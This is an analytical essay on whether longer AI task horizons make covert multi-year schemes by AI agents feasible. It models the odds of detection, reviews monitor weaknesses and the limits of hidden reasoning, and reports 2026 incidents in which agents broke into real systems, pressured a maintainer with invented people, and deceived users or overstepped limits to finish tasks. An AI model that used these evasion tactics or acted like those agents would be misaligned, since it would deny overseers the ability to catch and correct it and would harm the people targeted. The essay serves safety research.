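| 5% | 74% | 54% | 29% |
| 20% | 26% | 7% | 0.5% |

For an even chance of lasting two years, the monthly chance of discovery has to be below about 2.8%.

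In practice, the risk of detection changes over time. There was very little to find during Jia Tan's two years of mostly honest work on XZ, but Andres Freund found the backdoor within five weeks of its release. Suppose a scheme has a 0.1% chance of being detected in each of its first 22 months and a 30% chance in each of the next two. Its chance of staying hidden throughout is 48%, about the same as with a constant monthly risk of 3%, but nearly all the risk falls in the last two months.

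The hazard also differs between companies, so the average can mislead. Suppose half of all companies have a 1% chance of discovering a certain scheme each month, and the other half have a 20% chance. Then 40% of such schemes would stay hidden for two years, almost all of them at the companies with the 1% chance. If every company had the average chance of 10.5%, only 7% would stay hidden that long. Careful oversight at some companies therefore does little to reduce the danger at the others.

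### What a longer time horizon leaves unchanged

METR's tasks don't include an overseer that the agent has to hide from. An agent could go from a 40-hour horizon to a 400-hour one by making ruinous errors a tenth as often, without getting any better at hiding.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of doing all the work of a two-year scheme correctly and a 5% chance each month of being discovered. If its mistakes and its discovery are independent, the scheme has about a 15% chance of success. An agent that never made a mistake would succeed about 29% of the time, and a longer time horizon could not raise that figure. If the monthly chance of discovery were 20%, even an agent that made no mistakes would succeed only about once in 200 attempts.

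The two are probably not fully independent, because people notice some errors. An agent that made fewer of these errors would give itself away less often, but someone searching its records for another reason could still discover it.

Working faster would help an agent stay hidden if it shortened the scheme. With a 5% chance of detection each month, cutting the scheme from two years to six months raises the chance of staying hidden from 29% to 74%. But speed would not have shortened the XZ operation much, since most of it was waiting.

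Better concealment would lower the monthly chance of detection. Halving that chance from 5% to 2.5% would raise the chance of staying undetected for two years to 54%. Nobody has measured a doubling time for concealment skill, so we can't say how many doublings of the time horizon, if any, would accompany such an improvement.

Overseers could also lower the hazard of detection by checking less. Anthropic's staff interrupted their coding agents less and less often in late 2025, as the agents got better. According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, most people who use agents at technology companies let them act without asking permission. An agent can benefit from this without any skill at hiding. Christiano expected influence-seekers to gain influence in the same way, by being useful.

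But progress in AI also gives overseers better monitors, which companies can run on old records. To stay undetected, an agent that starts a two-year scheme today has to leave records that the monitors of two years from now won't flag.

### METR's assessment of four AI companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report is the most direct evidence of how well agents could hide in early 2026. METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

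Both limits apply once a company suspects something. They are less informative about a scheme that stays too small and dull to prompt an investigation.

METR's finding that agents were weak at stealth, strategy and anticipating an adversary rests partly on work by David Rein, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude. He collected 16 strategies that would work against the company's monitoring and 16 that wouldn't, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. 80,000 Hours also reports that agents gave incoherent justifications and drew attention to their own sabotage by checking whether it had worked. In a test of strategy that didn't involve hiding, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of four runs.

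These weaknesses matter because the safeguards had gaps. Rein could disable or fool Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, and he didn't think they were likely to catch any particular hostile act. He still estimated that the company would catch a rogue agent within days, or weeks at most, because an agent has to take many actions to achieve anything significant. Anthropic could then find and undo most of what it had done.

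If discovery took two weeks on average at a constant hazard, an agent would have a 12% chance of lasting a month and effectively no chance of lasting two years. But Rein had in mind an agent that is busy all the time. Suppose instead that overseers have a 5% chance of catching each hostile act. An agent that needs 100 such acts has a 0.6% chance of completing them all undetected. One that needs eight, the number of malicious commits in the XZ operation, has a 66% chance, whether it spreads them over a week or two years. We can therefore infer little from Rein's estimate about a scheme that consists mostly of legitimate work.

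The assessment is also nine months old, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information. METR stands by its conclusions, though it admits that it seldom pushed back on redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.

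### Planning without written reasoning

Rein could think in private, an advantage that an agent would lack. METR found that Anthropic's monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming.

An agent does much of its thinking in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and that no company's best model could carry out a long series of reasoning steps, each depending on the last, without writing them down. METR therefore thinks that monitoring agents by reading their reasoning is likely to work.

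How long this will last depends on how much a model can work out without writing. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes this ability as a key risk factor for scheming and uses METR's method to estimate a 50% time horizon for it. The models had to answer easy maths problems immediately, with no written reasoning. The human times are Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long a typical entrant in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, would need for each problem. Greenblatt found these estimates roughly reasonable, but they are a weaker basis than timing real people.

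For covert planning, this horizon matters more than METR's usual one. An agent with a 40-hour horizon may be able to work out a long scheme, but if it can do only a few minutes' worth of thinking silently, most of the plan has to appear in text that someone could read. If the silent horizon were five minutes, it would have to double almost nine times to reach 40 hours. That would take 32 months even at the current pace for software tasks, and the two horizons may not grow at the same rate. Skill at maths problems may also be a poor guide to silent planning about people.

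Evidence from models' internal states points the same way. Xu et al. (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for signs of the final answer in these states early in the chain of thought and found a rough indication of the answer but no precise plan. On tasks that combine several steps, clear signs of the answer appeared only at the end. The models seem to have worked out the answer as they wrote their reasoning.

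Limits on silent reasoning restrict making a plan more than carrying one out. Once an agent had settled on an aim, it might need only a little reasoning to see which duty to volunteer for, and it could easily do that much without writing it down.

An agent's written reasoning can also mislead an overseer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a cybersecurity test. In simulated versions of the test, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. An overseer who reads the reasoning has to decide whether the agent's apparent belief that nobody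 is at risk is an honest mistake.

### How long discovery took in 2026

The test that Järviniemi and colleagues investigated took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters turned off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

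The most serious actions resembled the XZ operation. An agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project, then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Jia Tan spent more than two years on the XZ operation, whereas all the agents' unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

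Discovery after about three days fits Rein's estimate for a busy agent. AISI acknowledges that this was partly luck. The alert came from general security monitoring, because the institute had no system to monitor the evaluation as it ran, and in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. Part of the effort also relied on public messages that one agent left with instructions for others working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used them.

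The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal took much longer to discover. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, the company emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the responsible agency. The agency saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on the 15th.

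OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept its access. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the government's anger at the delay.

Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems only because OpenAI had reported a similar breach first. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs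 and, by the next day, had found three such break-ins, the earliest from April. A setup mistake had connected the tests to the internet, although Claude's instructions said they were offline.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that that search missed. The company discovered it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 years of full-time work.

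The false police tip in Philadelphia was less serious. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form suggesting it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic publicly described this kind of behaviour two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

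| Incident | Agent acted | Developer or tester knew | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | about 3 days |
| Hugging Face breach | July | a week later | 1 week |
| Medicare portal breach | 19 June | by 12 August | at most 54 days |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | by 7 October | at most 81 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | 3 to 4 months |
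| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 6 to 8 months |

As far as anyone knows, none of these agents was hiding a long-term plan. Anthropic saw no evidence in its first three incidents that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. The agents' actions could go undiscovered for months simply because nobody was looking in the right place. An agent that tried to hide might have gone undetected for longer, although the agents METR tested were bad at hiding.

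The affected organisations detected little themselves. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its first group, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Automatic defences sometimes stopped the act without revealing who was behind it, as the spam filter in Philadelphia did. This also happened in Anthropic's tests, when Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the episode only when it searched its transcripts. Most of these discoveries depended on a developer keeping complete records and deciding to read them. An agent working for a customer who keeps no such records would face a much lower risk of detection.

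Once a developer starts looking, the chance of discovery can jump, and one discovery can lead to others. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI responded to its own incident by scanning about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour that it had missed. This makes running many schemes at once riskier for a model. If each scheme has a 1% chance of discovery per month, a single scheme has a 79% chance of staying hidden for two years, but ten independent schemes have only a 9% chance of all staying hidden. If the first discovery leads to a search that exposes the rest, the model has only that 9% chance of keeping any of them hidden.

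Discovery doesn't always lead to a warning, though. Nolan (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, in events much like those that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks, but the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Staff who know about an incident can stop the agents involved, but other companies have no reason to search their own records until they hear of it.

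The table includes only detected incidents, so we can't infer the detection hazard directly from the fact that half of them came to light within two months. An incident from 2026 that takes three years to find can't be in the table yet. Suppose incidents happen at an even rate throughout one year and each has a 5% monthly chance of discovery. The average incident would take about 20 months to come to light. At the end of the year, people would know about only a quarter of them, and those would have taken an average of 3.6 months to find. Short delays among the known cases are therefore compatible with a low detection hazard and many undiscovered incidents.

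Anthropic's larger search gives some reassurance. It covered 481 million transcripts, found all four known incidents again, and found nothing else as serious. But four is a small sample, and a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

A company can estimate how much bad behaviour its monitors miss by planting examples and counting how many the monitors flag. These tests matter more because companies mostly use their own models as monitors, so a model with a hidden aim might be reviewing its own transcripts. According to 80,000 Hours, as of May companies mostly didn't regard that kind of collusion as a problem yet and weren't running these tests at scale.

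## Whether longer tasks bring longer aims

An agent that could stay hidden for two years would do so only if it had an aim worth the trouble. Growth in task horizons makes such an aim more likely only if learning to finish longer tasks also gives agents longer-term aims.

### The argument from persistence

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that language models' lack of wants and their failure at long tasks were more or less the same fact, so he expected both to change together. He was responding to people who had noticed that the models didn't seem to want anything, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds.

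He uses "want" in a behaviourist sense, which makes no claim about feelings or inner workings. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense, because it gets there whatever its opponent plays. The argument has four steps:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into problems that nobody foresaw.
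2. An agent that drifted towards a new target at each problem would rarely reach the original one, so success requires returning to the same target again and again.
3. Returning to a target despite obstacles is what wanting means here, so agents that are good at long tasks want things.
4. What an agent wants need not be what its developers trained it to pursue.

Soares admits that he offers even less support for the last step than for the others. His example is human evolution, which gave people a taste for good meals and admiring friends because these once went along with having many descendants. People kept those tastes but invented birth control, which lets them have fewer descendants. If an agent similarly acquires an aim that only happened to accompany its training target, anyone who tries to shut it down is another obstacle for it to get around.

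Some evidence supports the second step. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* hypothesizes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks, and tests agents on simple exercises for each. Scores on an adaptability exercise borrowed from developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. That doesn't prove that adaptability causes success, since better models tend to do better at most things.

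### Aims that end with the task

The third step is true by definition, so it proves less than it seems to. A language model asked to achieve X will look for ways around the obstacles to X, and if the next person asks for Y, it will do the same for Y. By Soares's definition, it wanted X and then wanted Y. His critics reply that this kind of wanting isn't dangerous, because a user can change it with new instructions. A dangerous aim would have to survive new instructions, and nothing in the first three steps implies that a model's aims would.

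One answer to the critics is that nobody can plan a long task fully in advance, because every surprise multiplies the possibilities, so something has to keep thinking throughout. But a person or a program can ask a model at each stage what to do next, and the model needs no aim of its own between questions. Cursor's browser project worked roughly like this. With a different task list, the same agents would have built something else just as persistently.

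Whether an agent acquires longer aims also depends on how developers train it. Suppose a company wants an agent for six-month projects. It could reward the agent for the result after six months, or it could have people rate each hour of work by how promising it looks. Hourly ratings give the agent less reason to acquire an aim that reaches six months ahead, but they may also produce a less capable agent. Training on final results is slow, because even an agent that works five times as fast as a person would need more than a month for each attempt.

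A review posted under Soares's essay accepts the link between long tasks and wanting but describes three ways disaster could be avoided. The agent could want to be honest and helpful strongly enough to override its other aims. Its aim could be one that never makes turning against people look attractive. Or developers could keep people involved instead of building agents that pursue long goals alone, though commercial pressure works against this.

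An aim that ends with the task can still last for years if the task does. An agent with an afternoon's work gains little from extra access because it has no time to use it. If an agent is told to run a shop at a profit for three years, being hard to replace could help it from the first month. Longer assignments could therefore lead to longer influence-seeking even if no agent acquires an aim of its own. An agent whose aim ends with its assignment would have no reason to continue afterwards, but it might resist anyone who tried to end the assignment early.

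### Long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science*, reaches a stronger conclusion. It begins with an advanced AI system that aims to maximise its reward. If people may withhold the reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove their control when it gets the chance. The article extends this argument to "long-term planning agents" in general, meaning systems that choose the plans they expect to best serve a goal over a long period. Almost any such goal is easier to reach if nobody can interfere.

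Cohen and colleagues next argue that tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until it ends, and a test that offered a real opportunity to escape control would itself be dangerous. They conclude that the law should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

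The argument about incentives is sound for an agent that compares plans by their distant results, but a time horizon can't show whether an agent does this. An agent could finish a 40-hour task by planning towards the end, or by taking a sensible next step several hundred times. Growth in horizons makes long-term planning agents more likely, because planning ahead helps with long tasks, but it doesn't show that today's agents plan this way. *Position* (2025) responds to similar worries by proposing to regulate agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which are easier to observe than how an agent chooses its plans.

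The premise about testing doesn't yet hold, since testers have caught current agents deceiving people many times. But it concerns more capable agents, which may be the first that could keep up a scheme for months.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

If an agent steadily pursued a wrong goal, its failures should resemble one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether they do. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

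error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model picks the same wrong option every time, and 1 if all the error comes from variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on questions covering science, general knowledge, software repair and risky AI behaviour. In every setting, failures became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Failures were still less consistent in the longer attempts, although long and short attempts succeeded about equally often.

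Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

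Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence against the idea that agents automatically become more single-minded as their tasks get longer. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even while consistent errors become more serious. If bias² goes from 1 to 2 and variance from 1 to 4, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67% even though the consistent part of the error has doubled.

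The measure would also miss a competent schemer, because error-incoherence describes only errors, and an agent that did its assigned work well to win trust would make few. Hägele and colleagues add that their tasks had clear right answers. They worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve if developers reward something other than what they intend. Christiano's influence-seekers arise where there is this kind of mismatch.

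Variance between runs matters for a slow scheme because the scheme would probably span many runs. An agent that pursued a different wrong goal in each run would make no progress over two years, however persistent it was within a run. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent usually can't take a real action several times and average the results. Notes could keep the agent's aim consistent instead, since later runs could start from an aim that an earlier run had written down.

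### What agents did for power and for their tasks

METR's Frontier Risk Report examined what agents had done by early 2026, using incidents from published safety documents, private reports by companies and METR's own tests. It rated each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deceptiveness (what the agent did to avoid detection or hide the evidence). It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment and to benchmarks presented as measures of propensity.

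On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent acted egregiously to gain long-term power. The incidents later in 2026 seem to fit this pattern. For example, the agent that invented people to pressure a maintainer was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge.

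So agents were willing to break rules, and they did so to complete their immediate tasks. The lack of egregious cases of power-seeking is moderately reassuring, because METR also found that agents were bad at concealment, so a large grab for power would probably have been noticed. A long series of small gains in access might have gone unnoticed, and none of those gains would count as egregious.

The absence of such cases is weaker evidence about future agents. The best public agent of early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If agents' aims grow only as long as the tasks they can do, there was no reason to expect year-long aims from agents like that. Soares and his critics would both have predicted what METR found, so the finding isn't evidence for either side.

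### Which traits training spreads

Agents that deceive people to appear finished are pursuing something closer to the grader's approval than to the task itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures in reinforcement learning that make such traits more or less common. A trait can be any measurable feature of behaviour, such as checking one's work or reasoning about what the grader wants.

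*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the same problem with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If *p* is the share of attempts that show a trait, and training copies attempts in proportion to their reward, the equation in its simplest form is

change in p = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts show a trait, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 while the rest earn 0.5. If each round of training copies attempts in proportion to their reward, the trait's share rises to 1.2% after one round and to about half after 25. Real training doesn't copy attempts so neatly, but the example shows how a small advantage can make a rare trait common. The trait need not cause the higher reward. In a simple simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking* tied rewards to the hidden quality of each action and gave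 some actions a trait that was only correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. A trait that never appears has no covariance with reward, so selection can't make it more common.

The framework by van der Weij and colleagues predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is to work out what earns reward and do that. To see why variety could matter, suppose a developer runs 100,000 training attempts, split evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced in 10,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, but in only 100 if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced in all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

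*Physics of RL*, a separate toy model, gives a similar result. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning can take over even if it is very rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more varied the training has to be. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also works across environments and is harmless. Variety therefore favours general strategies, including the persistence that Soares describes, whether or not they are dangerous.

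Experiments on real models have had mixed results so far. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI used invented documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that their grader favored one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, but one failed replication can't show that.

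A reward-seeker doesn't necessarily have long aims. Training selects for behaviour that earns reward on the training task, so it can favour planning only as far ahead as the plan can affect that reward. If an agent gives up some reward during a task to gain access that is useful only after the task ends, it earns less reward overall, and training should weaken the habit. Training on month-long tasks can therefore directly favour month-long aims, but not two-year ones.

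Longer aims could still arise indirectly. An agent that learns to collect access early because it often helps later may keep doing so over periods longer than its training tasks. Developers can also train agents on simulated time, where a year like Vending-Bench's takes far less than a year to run. A reward could then depend on a reputation that the agent built eleven simulated months earlier. Anyone who wants agents to manage a business has a good reason to train them this way. *Apollo Update May 2026* lists reinforcement learning on longer tasks among the trends that Apollo Research wants to study, because tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do.
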